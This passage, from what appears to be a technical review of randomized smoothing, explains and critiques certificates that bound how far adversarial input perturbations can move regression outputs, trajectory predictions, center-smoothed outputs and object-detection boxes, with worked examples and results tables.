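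The count also ignores whether an unacceptable output is too low or too high. In the edge example, with a tolerance of 2.5 pixels, only 38% of the noisy outputs are acceptable, so α-smoothing cannot certify anything at a required probability of 50% or more. But the median has a certified radius of 0.5σ for the same tolerance. About 31% of the outputs are too low and 31% too high, and the median leaves the range only if one of these groups grows to about half of the outputs. α-smoothing combines the two groups, so it has to allow for all 62% being on the same side.

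α-smoothing is also one of the methods that Zhang and Frank criticise for centring the accepted range on the base model's output. Moving the centre to the smoothed output is not a valid repair, they argue, because that output is itself random and the proof requires a range that does not depend on the samples. One remedy would be to compute the centre from a separate batch of noisy copies, much as Cohen and colleagues guess a label with one batch and certify it with another. The percentile lemma doesn't have this problem, because its interval always contains the smoothed model's own clean median.

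### Using the variance and the slope

Zhang and Frank return to the mean, but they add the information that the simple bound leaves out. Their first certificate uses C, the variance of the base model's outputs under noise. If the mean may shift by at most ε2, the certified radius is

R = σ√log(1 + ε2²/C),

where log is the natural logarithm. They derive this with the calculus of variations, but there is a shorter route. Let w be the density ratio, which measures how much more likely each noisy image becomes when the centre of the noise moves from x to x′. The shift in the mean equals the covariance between the output and w at x. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the output is √C, and for Gaussian noise that of w is √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1). Setting the product equal to ε2 and solving for R gives the formula.

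The covariance reaches this limit for the worst-case function, whose output minus its mean is proportional to w − 1. The output is therefore highest on the images that the attack makes more common. For Gaussian noise, it grows exponentially in the direction of the attack.

In the edge example, C = 25, and a tolerance of 2.5 gives ε2²/C = 0.25. The radius is σ√log(1.25), or about 0.47σ, roughly 75 times the radius certifiable from the range alone. It is slightly less than the median's 0.5σ because the variance does not determine the shape of the distribution.

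Few real networks respond exponentially to a small change. The second certificate excludes such behaviour where it can by also using G, the length of the smoothed model's gradient at x. The largest possible shift at radius R is then

R·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The first term is the shift of a linear function with slope G. This function has variance σ²G² under the noise, which leaves a variance of C − σ²G² for the nonlinear part. The second term is the most that the nonlinear part can contribute. The worst-case function now combines a linear function and an exponential, and the worst attack points along the gradient.

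If the network in the example is linear, the slope accounts for all the variance. Then G = 5/σ, the second term vanishes, and the shift reaches 2.5 at R = 0.5σ, the same radius as for the median. If the smoothed model is flat at x (G = 0) with the same variance, the radius is about 0.80σ. Adding the gradient can never reduce the radius, because the variance formula already uses the least favourable slope.

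Estimating G doesn't require access to the network's internals. The gradient equals the average of (output × noise) divided by σ², so the noisy runs already provide the necessary data. The formula needs only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer samples to estimate than every component of a gradient with hundreds of dimensions. The confidence intervals for C and G are asymptotic, so they become exact only as the number of samples grows. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that their intervals are not guaranteed to be strictly valid for a finite number of samples, whereas the bounds that Chiang and colleagues get from sorted outputs are.

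For their experiment on rotated digits from the MNIST dataset, Zhang and Frank used a version that also takes account of the limited range of angles. It has no closed formula, so a computer searches for the worst-case function, which is now clipped at both ends of the range. With a tolerance of 10° and the best noise level for each method, the mean certified radii on 100 digits were:

| Method | Mean radius | Digits certified at 0.15 with a correct prediction |
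|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and range | 0.090 | 2 |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 39 |
| Mean, variance, gradient and range | 0.210 | 95 |

α-smoothing certified nothing for 6 of the digits. At noise levels of 0.5 and above it failed on all 100, since too few noisy outputs stayed within 10°. The gradient certificate worked best at the strongest noise tested, 0.75. Zhang and Frank repeated the comparison with a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, allowing a shift of 6 years. The mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of 100 faces.

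The methods are not compared on quite equal terms. All of them used a "success probability" of 0.9, but for α-smoothing this is the required chance of an acceptable output, while for the gradient certificate it is the confidence in the estimates. The main results also omit the percentile lemma, which would have been a stronger baseline in cases like the edge example.

Zhang and Frank also attacked their own certificates on the 100 digits, at a noise level of 0.5. In the 82 cases where the attack succeeded within its search limit, it needed a perturbation 3.4 times the certified radius on average, so the bounds are conservative. But on two digits it succeeded inside the certified radius, once with a perturbation 39% of that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute these two failures to sampling error, and two in 100 is within the failure rate that their confidence level allows. A user who wants a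 guarantee for each input would need a much higher confidence level.

### Several numbers at once

For a vector, the simplest method is to certify each coordinate separately. Each coordinate's interval holds for every perturbation within ε1, so the intervals all hold at once and form a hyperrectangle, a box with one side per coordinate. The only difference from certifying a single number is that it takes more samples, because the coordinates must share the total allowed risk of an unlucky estimate.

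The box usually contains outputs that no attack can produce. Suppose the network predicts two coordinates, and an attacker can move each by up to 2.5 pixels, but the two require changing the image in perpendicular directions. Using the whole attack budget on one coordinate leaves none for the other, so the reachable outputs form a disc of radius 2.5. The corners of the box around that disc are 3.5 pixels from its center. With 24 such coordinates, the corners are almost five times as far from the center as the farthest reachable output. The box is even looser when coordinates always move together, since the reachable outputs then lie on a line through it.

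Treating coordinates separately also changes the prediction itself. Chiang and colleagues note that a percentile is always an output the base model can produce, while an average may not be. The claim about percentiles is true for a single number but can fail for vectors. If the noisy outputs are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) equally often, the median of each coordinate is 1, so the smoothed output is (1, 1), which is not one of the three. Rotating the coordinate system can also change both the prediction and the box.

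### Predicting where pedestrians will walk

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of smoothing in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*. The base models take a pedestrian's nine most recent positions and predict the next twelve, a vector of 24 coordinates covering 4.8 seconds. The input radius was 0.1 metres for the whole observed path, enough to move one position by 10 centimetres or all nine by about 3 centimetres each.

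Mean smoothing needs a bounded range, which a predicted position doesn't naturally have, so Bahari and colleagues clamped every coordinate to the smallest and largest values the model had predicted on its training data. Median smoothing didn't need this step and gave considerably smaller boxes.

They also placed a denoiser, a separate network that removes part of the added noise, in front of the predictor. The proof still holds because the denoiser and predictor together can count as the base model. For smoothed models with an average final error of 1.2 metres, the denoiser reduced the half-diagonal of the box for the last position from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

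Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly at low noise. The best predictor, EqMotion, missed the true final position by an average of 1.12 metres before smoothing and 1.14 metres after. Its error at the worst point in the certified box averaged 2.07 metres, slightly more than the 2.00 metres for D-Pool, a less accurate predictor. The boxes are still too large for planning in a crowd. The path predicted by the smoothed EqMotion collided with another pedestrian's true path in 10.6% of cases, but the certified region contained at least one other pedestrian in 57% of cases.

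The boxes might have to be larger still, because Bahari and colleagues used only 100 noisy runs, and the algorithm in the paper's first version takes the percentiles directly from those runs, with no margin for sampling error. At their lowest noise level, σ = 0.08, the upper limit is the 89th percentile. For 99.9% confidence in a single coordinate, that limit would have to be the 99th smallest of the 100 outputs instead of the 90th. But the small number of runs makes the method fast. Running them in parallel on one graphics card increased the time per prediction from 0.07 to 0.10 seconds.

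Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, count acceptable outputs instead. A predicted path is acceptable if its average distance from the true path is below a threshold, such as 2 metres. Many predictors output several candidate paths, so there are two versions of the certificate. The lenient version requires the best of 20 candidates to be acceptable, and the strict version requires every path the model might output to be acceptable. In both versions, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy run meets the requirement.

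They tested the lenient version on four predictors, with 10,000 noisy copies per input. Smoothing left Trajectron++'s average error almost unchanged, at 0.26 to 0.28 metres compared with 0.29 before. MemoNet's error rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres at the strongest noise.

One selected pedestrian from the same data illustrates the strict version. With a 2-metre threshold, Trajectron++ and another predictor, MID, each had a certified radius of 0.73 metres, the most that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at that noise level. MemoNet and AgentFormer got no certificate until the threshold was 3 metres, and then their radii were only 0.17 and 0.25 metres. Predictors that deliberately suggest paths in different directions will tend to fail the strict version, even if one of the paths is right.

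These radii are larger than the 0.1 metres of Bahari and colleagues, but the guarantee is weaker. Checking whether a path is acceptable requires the pedestrian's true future path, so the certificate can be computed for recorded data but not in a moving car. The proof also ensures only that at least half of the noisy runs on a perturbed input meet the requirement, not that the path the system returns does.

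The theorem also guarantees less than the definition requires, because it limits the combined perturbation of everyone in the scene, while the definition allows each person to be perturbed by the full radius. For a pedestrian with three neighbours, a certified radius of 0.73 metres therefore protects against simultaneous changes of only about 0.37 metres per person.

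## Center smoothing: a certificate for any metric

Boxes, sentences and images have no median, but we can measure the distance between two boxes, two sentences or two images. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing uses only these distances to combine noisy outputs. It finds the smallest ball that contains half of the outputs and returns its center.

The ball of radius r around an output z is the set of all outputs within distance r of z. Under the Jaccard distance, for example, the ball of radius 0.2 around a box contains every region whose intersection over union with that box is at least 0.8. The smoothed output f̄(x) is the center of the smallest ball that contains the base model's output on a noisy copy of x with probability at least one half, and r\*(x) is the radius of that ball. If several balls are equally small, f̄(x) can be the center of any of them.

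### Why the output cannot move far

Center smoothing applies the smoothing bound to the event that the noisy output lies within distance R of f̄(x). If this event has probability above Φ(ε1/σ) at x, which is 84% when ε1 equals σ, then its probability at any x′ within ε1 of x is still above Φ(ε1/σ − ε1/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2. So R has to be large enough for the ball of radius R around f̄(x) to contain the noisy output at x with probability above Φ(ε1/σ).

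Two balls now matter at x′:

- The ball of radius R around f̄(x) holds more than half of the noisy outputs at x′, as just shown.
- The ball of radius r\*(x′) around f̄(x′) holds at least half of them, by definition.

The two shares add up to more than 1, so the balls must have some output y in common. By the triangle inequality,

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ d(f̄(x), y) + d(y, f̄(x′)) ≤ R + r\*(x′).

Nobody can measure r\*(x′), because the attacker chooses x′. But r\*(x′) is the smallest radius with which any ball holds half of the outputs at x′, and the ball of radius R around f̄(x) already does so. Therefore r\*(x′) ≤ R, and the smoothed output moves by at most 2R. (The printed proof refers to the outputs at x in this last step, where it needs those at x′.)

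For a single number, the median is a better method than center smoothing, whose proof works for any metric but gives a looser guarantee. In the earlier example of an object's edge (standard deviation 5 pixels, ε1/σ = 0.5), the ball must hold 69% of the noisy outputs, so R is 5.1 pixels and the guarantee is 10.2 pixels, compared with 2.5 for the median. Distances alone don't show whether an output lies to the left or the right, so center smoothing has to allow for shifts that the median can rule out.

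### Finding the center from samples

In practice, the procedure has only a finite list of noisy outputs and has to find a small ball containing half of them. Kumar and Goldstein use a rule that works for every metric. For each output, they compute the median of its distances to all the sampled outputs, including itself. They then return the output with the smallest median distance.

Suppose a network reads a word from a scan, and five noisy copies give "tumor", "tumour", "tumors", "humor" and "normal". The edit distances from "tumor" to the five are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 5, with a median of 1. The median is 2 for "tumour", "tumors" and "humor", and 5 for "normal". The smoothed output is "tumor", which has the smallest median.

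The radius this rule finds is at most twice the smallest possible one. Suppose the smallest ball that covers half of the sampled outputs has radius r. Any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, since each is within r of the center. A ball of radius 2r around any one of them therefore covers that half of the sample, so that output has a median distance of 2r or less. The rule picks the output with the smallest median distance, so its radius is also at most 2r. The factor of 2 can occur when the smallest ball contains only outputs at two opposite ends, because a ball centered on either end needs twice the radius to reach the other.

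This approximation raises the bound from 2R to 3R, because the ball around the output at x′ may now have a radius of up to 2R instead of R, and the ball around the output at x adds another R. In general, an approximation within a factor β gives (1 + β)R. The proof needs β at x′, where no samples have been drawn, so the factor must hold for every possible set of outputs and can't be replaced by a smaller one measured at x.

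Whether β can be improved depends on the distance. Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for some metrics. Kumar and Goldstein note that it can be found exactly when the outputs come from a small discrete set, which restores the 2R bound. For Euclidean distance, known algorithms can approximate the smallest radius to any desired accuracy.

Those algorithms belong to a larger literature on minimum enclosing balls. *A Sub-linear Time Framework for Geometric Optimization with Outliers in High Dimensions* (2020) defines a version of the problem in which the ball may leave out a given share of the points. When that share is one half, this is the problem center smoothing has to solve. In the paper, an approximate solution may be a ball that is slightly too large and covers slightly too few points. Center smoothing could use such a ball, because its practical version already allows coverage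 slightly below one half.

Other shortcuts fit less well. *Minimum Enclosing Ball Revisited* (2019) builds a ball around one randomly chosen point and gets within a factor of slightly more than 4, under a stability condition. It fails if the chosen point is an outlier, which happens about half the time when half of the points are outliers. *Towards the methodology for solving the minimum enclosing ball and related problems* (2024) describes a method by Chakraborty, Pratap, Roy and Saraf that encloses a small random sample completely. Its radius is at most that of a ball around all the points, which a single distant outlier can make arbitrarily large. Both results are also for Euclidean space, so they do not help with boxes or text.

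### Slack, fresh samples and abstention

A ball that holds half of a sample may hold slightly less than half of the true distribution. If both balls in the proof held less than half, they might not overlap. Kumar and Goldstein therefore introduce a slack Δ. The ball around the output at x′ has to hold only 1/2 − Δ of the probability, but the ball around the output at x must still hold more than 1/2 + Δ after the perturbation. Together these shares exceed 1, so the balls must overlap.

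With n = 10,000 samples, Δ = 0.05 and an allowed failure probability of α1 = 0.005, the smoothed model runs as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy outputs and choose the one with the smallest median distance. That median is the radius of its ball.
2. Draw 10,000 fresh noisy outputs and count the share ρ that falls inside this ball.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error, Δ1 = √(ln(2/α1)/(2n)), which is about 0.017 here. If ρ − Δ1 is below 1/2 − Δ = 0.45, abstain. Otherwise return the chosen output.

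The second batch has to be newly sampled because the rule chose the center for having many neighbours in the first batch. Reusing the first batch would overestimate the fraction of outputs inside the ball.

α1 covers two ways in which the samples can mislead, each with a probability of at most 0.0025. The first concerns the radius. Consider the smallest ball that truly holds 1/2 + Δ1, or 51.7%, of the distribution. About 5,170 of the 10,000 outputs should fall inside it. If at least 5,000 do, the best ball for the sample cannot be larger than this one, and the rule's ball is at most twice as large. If fewer than 5,000 do, the chosen ball may be too big. The second risk is that the fresh batch overstates the ball's share by more than Δ1.

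In this example, the procedure abstains if ρ is below 46.7%. This should be rare, because ρ should be close to 50%, with a typical sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points. Schuchardt and colleagues used the same settings for their molecular forces, and their smoothed model never abstained. When an input is ambiguous, a smoothed classifier abstains, whereas center smoothing gives a large certified radius, because it can always find a ball containing half of the outputs, however widely they are scattered.

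A smaller Δ gives a tighter certificate but more abstentions. With 2,000 samples, Δ1 rises to 0.039, and Δ = 0.05 would leave a margin smaller than the typical sampling error. Kumar and Goldstein give Δ = 0.8 for an experiment of that size, but they probably mean 0.08, since 1/2 + Δ cannot exceed 1.

### Certifying the radius

Certification needs a third batch of m noisy outputs at x. The procedure measures how far each one lies from the smoothed output that it has already returned, and sorts these distances. By the smoothing bound, a ball that holds more than 1/2 + Δ at every permitted x′ must hold more than

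p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε1/σ)

at x. To allow for sampling error with failure probability α2, the procedure uses a slightly larger share,

q = p + √(ln(1/α2)/(2m)).

R̂ is the distance within which a share q of the third batch falls, and the certificate is ε2 = 3R̂.

For Δ = 0.05, m = 10,000 and α2 = 0.005, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.126 and the sampling margin is 0.016. At ε1/σ = 1, p is Φ(1.126) = 0.870 and q is 0.886. The table compares q with the share that would be enough with unlimited samples and no slack.

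| ε1/σ | Share needed in theory | q | Outputs of 10,000 that may lie farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.566 | about 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.751 | about 2,500 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.886 | about 1,100 |
| 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.964 | about 360 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.9995 | 4 |

At a ratio of 2, one of the most distant outputs sets the radius. At about 2.01, the procedure fails because q, which is a fraction of the sampled outputs, would have to exceed 1. The molecular certificates of Schuchardt and colleagues went up to 2σ. With a million samples, the default in Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, the margin shrinks to 0.0016 and the limit on the ratio rises to about 2.8.

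Most of this limit comes from the choice of inequality. The margin holds for all distances at once, but the procedure needs only one quantile, fixed in advance, so the binomial calculation that Chiang and colleagues use for the median would be enough. With 10,000 samples and a ratio of 2, it would allow about 135 outputs to lie farther away instead of 4, and certification would remain possible up to a ratio of about 3.1.

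R̂ is not zero even in the first row of the table, where there is no attack. This is because the practical smoothed output is random, so two runs on the same input can return different outputs, and the certificate has to cover that difference too. In the edge example, the slack, the sampling margin and the factor of 3 together raise the guaranteed bound from 10.2 to about 17 pixels.

### Where each failure probability enters

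The risk that the third batch makes R̂ too small is α2, and it applies once, at the clean input. The risk that the smoothed model returns a point that is not a good center is α1, and it applies when the model runs at the perturbed input. With both set to 0.005, the guarantee holds with 99% probability.

The certificate is valid even if the procedure returns a poor center at the clean input. The procedure measures R̂ from the center it returned, so a badly placed center leads to larger distances and a weaker certificate.

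Kumar and Goldstein's argument covers each x′ separately, because the smoothed model draws new noise every time it runs, although they state the theorem as if a single 99% chance covered every x′ together. An attacker who submits 1,000 perturbed inputs gets 1,000 draws, and at a 0.5% risk per draw, up to five could fail on average. The real number is probably much lower, since the inequalities are conservative and a bad draw does not necessarily move the output far. But a system that faces repeated attempts needs a smaller α1. This requires only a modestly larger margin, because the margin depends on α1 only through its logarithm. Reducing α1 from 0.005 to 0.000005 raises the margin Δ1 from 0.017 to 0.025 at the same number of samples.

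The theorem does not cover attacks that try to make the smoothed model abstain. Such attacks seem hard to carry out, because abstention depends almost entirely on sampling error.

### When the certificate is empty

The Jaccard distance never exceeds 1, so a bound of 3R̂ guarantees nothing once R̂ reaches 1/3. At ε1/σ = 1, a useful certificate therefore requires about 89% of the noisy boxes to have an intersection over union (IoU) above 2/3 with the returned box. Guaranteeing an IoU of at least 0.5 under attack requires R̂ ≤ 1/6, so the same share of noisy boxes must have an IoU of at least 0.83 with the returned box. With an exact center, the bound would be 2R̂, which guarantees nothing once R̂ reaches 1/2.

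Distances that satisfy only the relaxed triangle inequality, with its constant γ, lose more. Two outputs in a ball of radius r can then be 2γr apart, so the approximation factor becomes 2γ. Combining the two balls at x′ costs another factor of γ. The result is

ε2 = γ(1 + 2γ)R̂.

For γ = 1, the bound is 3R̂. For γ = 2, which applies to LPIPS and the cosine distance, it is 10R̂, so if the distance has a maximum of 1, the certificate is vacuous once R̂ reaches 0.1.

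Converting to a true metric first gives a tighter certificate. With the square root of LPIPS, the procedure chooses the same center with a radius of √R̂, so the certificate is 3√R̂, or 9R̂ after squaring. The improvement is larger for Dice distance, where γ = 3/2 gives a direct certificate of 6R̂. If R̂ is 0.1, the direct certificate is 0.6. Converting R̂ to Jaccard distance gives 0.18, which triples to 0.55 and converts back to a Dice distance of 0.375. For vectors whose length does not matter, Kumar and Goldstein tested the angle between them, which satisfies the exact triangle inequality and so needs only the factor of 3.

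### Outliers and scatter

In the five-word example, replacing "normal" with a page of random letters would not change the result, because "tumor" would still have a median distance of 1. An outlier outside the smallest ball can move any distance away without affecting the center, so the base model's outputs do not need to be bounded.

The certified radius is less tolerant of outliers than the center. Suppose a detector finds no face in 1% of the noisy copies, and each of those counts as a distance of 1. The center doesn't move, and at ε1/σ = 1 the certificate is also unaffected, because 11% of the outputs may lie outside the ball. But at a ratio of 2 only 0.05% may lie outside, so R̂ becomes 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing. More samples would help, since that share could in theory rise to 2.3%.

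Kumar and Goldstein compared their certificates with a known bound on how far the average output can move, which applies only to Euclidean distance. At ε1/σ = 2, that bound allows the average of 28 by 28 pixel images to move by 19, about 68% of the largest possible distance between two such images. For networks that compress or reconstruct images, center smoothing gave smaller bounds at every input radius they tested. The comparison somewhat favours center smoothing, because the bound for averages holds for every input and uses only the range of pixel values, whereas center smoothing uses outputs sampled near one input.

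For outputs with many dimensions, scatter is a bigger problem than outliers. Consider a network that returns its input x, a vector of 1,000 values, unchanged, with Euclidean distance and ε1/σ = 2. The ideal center is x, and an attack moves it by exactly ε1. But the noise changes all 1,000 values, so each noisy output lies about 32σ, or 16ε1, from x. The sampled center is one of these noisy outputs, so two runs on the same input typically return outputs about 20ε1 apart, and the certificate is nearly 70ε1. Center smoothing is therefore most useful for networks that remove most of the noise themselves.

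This also helps explain why Kumar and Goldstein obtained better certificates at higher ratios of ε1 to σ. For a fixed ε1, doubling the ratio halves the noise. In the copying example, each noisy output then lies about half as far from x, and the larger q adds little because nearly all the distances are similar. The certificate falls from about 130ε1 to 70ε1 as the ratio goes from 1 to 2. If the network copies a single number, the distances vary much more, and the larger q slightly outweighs the reduction in noise.

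Scatter can also matter more than accuracy. Schuchardt and colleagues applied center smoothing to two further networks for molecular forces, SchNet and SphereNet. SphereNet was more accurate, but for perturbations of up to 2 femtometres its average certified change was 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å, depending on the molecule, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet.

The certificate could be tighter. The proof uses R̂ to bound the radius of the smallest ball at x′, but it could use the radius of any ball that holds a share p of the outputs at x, wherever its center is. In the copying example, a ball around the average of the noisy outputs needs a radius of 34σ, compared with 46σ around the sampled center. Using the smaller radius for that part of the proof would reduce the certificate from nearly 70ε1 to about 57ε1, but would require estimating one more quantile.

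### Large outputs

Comparing every pair among 10,000 outputs takes about 50 million distance calculations, and all the outputs have to stay in memory. Colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with four bytes per value, would take up about 126 gigabytes.

Kumar and Goldstein's appendix gives a variant called Smooth-HD for such cases. It draws about 30 noisy outputs as candidate centers. It then draws the main sample in small batches, records the distance from each candidate to each new output, and discards the batch. It returns the candidate with the smallest median distance. With 10,000 samples, this takes 300,000 distance calculations, and only the candidates and the current batch need to be in memory. The check with a fresh sample and the certification work as before.

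The guarantee stays the same if at least one candidate falls inside the smallest ball that holds 1/2 + Δ1 of the distribution, because that candidate is within 2r of every other output in the ball. Each candidate has a better than even chance of landing there, so the chance that all 30 miss is below (1/2)³⁰, about one in a billion. Kumar and Goldstein leave this chance out of the stated failure probability. Thirty candidates can still give a worse center than 10,000 would, which makes the certified radius larger but still valid.

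### Alternatives from 2026

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to tighten or replace center smoothing for distances in general. Recent methods improve on it for particular kinds of output. For example, Zhang and Frank's certificates apply to outputs that are a single number.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify feature vectors, the lists of numbers that an image encoder passes on to later stages of a model. They scale each vector to length 1 and average it over noisy copies of the image. Let s be the average cosine similarity between the noisy vectors and the base model's clean vector, and let S = (1 + s)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. For every perturbation up to ε1, the cosine similarity between the smoothed vector at x′ and the base model's clean vector is at least

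2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε1/σ) − 1,

provided that this is positive. The proof compares each noisy vector with one fixed vector, which gives a bounded score, and then applies the bound for means. It doesn't need the triangle inequality, so there is no factor of 3.

For s = 0.9 and ε1/σ = 0.5, the guaranteed similarity is 0.75, or an angle of 42°. If the noisy vectors all lay at a similarity of 0.9 (26°) from the sampled center, center smoothing would guarantee only 78°. But center smoothing compares two smoothed outputs, while Xia and colleagues compare the smoothed output with the base model's clean output, a mismatch that Zhang and Frank criticise. The smoothed model's clean output can be up to 26° from the base model's, so the bound between two smoothed outputs is 42° + 26° = 68°, only slightly tighter than center smoothing's. Xia and colleagues' method also requires outputs that can be averaged, and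 it certifies only cosine similarity.

Center smoothing has a different problem when the noisy outputs form separate groups. If a pedestrian's box is on the left for half of the noisy copies and on the right for the other half, center smoothing can return a box from either side, and R̂ has to span the gap between them. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that may turn before or after another car passes. Its method sorts the noisy outputs into clusters, takes a trimmed average within each cluster, and returns one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to cluster size.

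The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the output for a perturbed input lies in one of several regions, one for each certified cluster. It does not limit the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, since even two runs on the same clean input can return different clusters. On data from a driving simulator, Figueiredo and colleagues' predictions were on average 27% closer to the true distribution than those of α-smoothing in Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. For a drone controller that could take several routes around obstacles, their method reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method. Trimmed averages require coordinates, so the method works for paths and control signals but not for text.

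## Bounding boxes and intersection over union

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a label such as "car", and an objectness score, which is the network's confidence that the box contains an object. A useful certificate guarantees that no permitted perturbation changes an object's label or moves its box too far, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). The percentile lemma gives an interval for any single coordinate. Detection also requires matching boxes from different noisy runs and converting the coordinate intervals into a bound on IoU.

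### Why a list of boxes is hard to certify

Detectors propose many more boxes than there are objects. In YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, every cell of a grid proposes several boxes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a deliberately small version with 13 by 13 cells and five boxes per cell, which proposes 845 boxes for an image of only 52 by 52 pixels.

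Non-maximum suppression then filters the proposals. It discards every box whose score is below a threshold, outputs the highest-scoring box that remains, and deletes all boxes that overlap it heavily. It repeats the last two steps until no boxes are left.

This filter can turn a tiny change in a score into a large change in the output. Suppose two proposals for the same car have scores of 0.81 and 0.80 and an IoU of 0.5 with each other. The detector outputs the box with 0.81 and deletes the other. If a perturbation lowers the higher score by 0.02, the detector outputs the other box instead, and the output changes by a Jaccard distance of 0.5 although neither proposal has moved. If a box's score falls below the threshold, the box disappears.

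### Sorting boxes into slots

Chiang and colleagues avoid analysing the filter by treating the whole detector, including suppression, as one function. Median smoothing requires that function to return a fixed number of values in a fixed order, but the number and order of the detected boxes can differ between noisy copies. They therefore put the boxes into a vector with numbered slots and fill any unused slots with infinity. Each slot also stores the box's label as a fifth number, which is certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

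The order of the boxes matters a great deal. Suppose they are sorted from top to bottom, and an image shows a car, then a dog, then another car. If the detector misses the dog in 40% of noisy copies, the lower car moves from slot 3 to slot 2 in those copies. Slot 2 then holds the dog in some copies and the lower car in others, slot 3 is sometimes empty, and neither object gets a certificate.

Binning limits this damage. Chiang and colleagues give each label its own group of slots, so a missing dog box no longer affects the car boxes. They also divide the image into a 3 by 3 grid and give each cell separate slots.

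They tested the method with YOLOv3 on 5,000 everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, with an input radius of 0.36 and noise of 0.25. They measured average precision (AP), which summarises precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects that the detector finds) across score thresholds. A predicted box is correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. For certified AP, the worst box within the certified intervals must reach this threshold.

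| Detector | AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv3 | 48.66% | none |
| Smoothed, sorted by score, no bins | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| Smoothed, sorted by location, no bins | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Smoothed, sorted by location, bins for label and location | 32.04% | 4.18% |
| The same without a denoiser | 9.49% | 0.44% |

The certified figure is low partly because the attack is large relative to the noise. At ε1/σ = 1.44, the lemma uses roughly the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, and the margin for sampling error widens these to about the 5th and 95th. An object's upper limit is therefore infinite unless the object appears in the same slot in about 95% of the noisy copies.

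Certified precision suffers from the opposite problem. An attacker might make false boxes appear, so every slot that could be non-empty under attack counts as a possible detection. A slot filled in little more than 5% of noisy copies is enough. The effect is visible in a separate test on 500 images with a strict score threshold of 0.8:

| Input radius | Certified precision | Certified recall | Possible boxes per 100 true objects |
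|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3% | 16.1% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 43 |

The last column comes from dividing recall by precision. At a radius of 0.36, the certificate still covers more than half of the objects that the smoothed detector finds without an attack. Most of the missing recall comes from the 84% of objects that the smoothed detector doesn't find at this threshold even on clean images.

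A more accurate base model doesn't necessarily give better certificates. Before smoothing, Mask R-CNN had an AP of 51.28%, higher than YOLOv3's, but its certified AP was only 1.67%. Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed YOLOv3, reduced its recall by just 1.1%, and concluded that the bound is probably quite loose. But the attack took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might reduce recall further.

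### From coordinate intervals to a bound on IoU

Given an interval for each edge of a box, the guaranteed overlap is the lowest IoU between the reference box and any box whose edges lie within those intervals. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to compute it.

**Plain interval arithmetic** replaces each operation in the IoU formula with its interval version. Suppose a reference box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and each edge of the predicted box lies within 1 of the matching reference edge. The predicted area is then between 8 × 8 = 64 and 12 × 12 = 144, and the intersection is between 64 and 100. The union equals 100 plus the predicted area minus the intersection, so its upper bound is 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. The lower bound on IoU is therefore 64/180, or about 0.36.

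No box has this IoU, because an area of 144 requires all four edges to lie outside the reference box, and the intersection is then 100 instead of 64.

**The exact extension** excludes such impossible combinations. If three edges stay fixed and the fourth moves away from its reference position, the IoU never rises. The IoU is therefore lowest when every edge is at one end of its interval, so only 2⁴ = 16 boxes need checking. In the example, the smallest box has the lowest IoU, 64/100 = 0.64. The largest box has 100/144, or about 0.69, and a box shifted diagonally by 1 has 81/119, or about 0.68.

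With the usual threshold of 0.5, the exact bound certifies this prediction, but plain arithmetic does not. For any square box at this threshold, the exact bound allows each edge to be uncertain by up to 14.6% of the side length, compared with only 6.5% for plain arithmetic. If the intervals for the left and right edges overlap, the box could have zero width, so the guaranteed IoU is zero.

The 16-box rule was not new in 2024, since Chiang and colleagues used it for their certified AP. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues derive it from the partial derivatives of IoU and also give the exact maximum, which occurs when each edge is as close to its reference position as its interval allows. (Their printed formula for plain arithmetic adds the intersection to the union where it should subtract it. With that formula even a perfect box would score only 1/3 and could never pass a threshold of 0.5. Plain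 arithmetic did certify some boxes in their experiments, so their software presumably subtracts.)

### Certified runway detection

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues applied both bounds to a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. They used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, each 256 by 256 pixels. The network is small, with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. It outputs the four coordinates of a single box, so it doesn't need confidence scores or non-maximum suppression.

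The intervals for the coordinates came from existing verification software. CROWN bounds each output by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the dependencies that interval bound propagation loses. CROWN-IBP is a cheaper mixture of the two methods. This table gives the share of boxes with a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.5:

| Largest change per pixel | CROWN, exact IoU | CROWN, plain IoU | CROWN-IBP, exact IoU | CROWN-IBP, plain IoU |
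|---|---|---|---|---|
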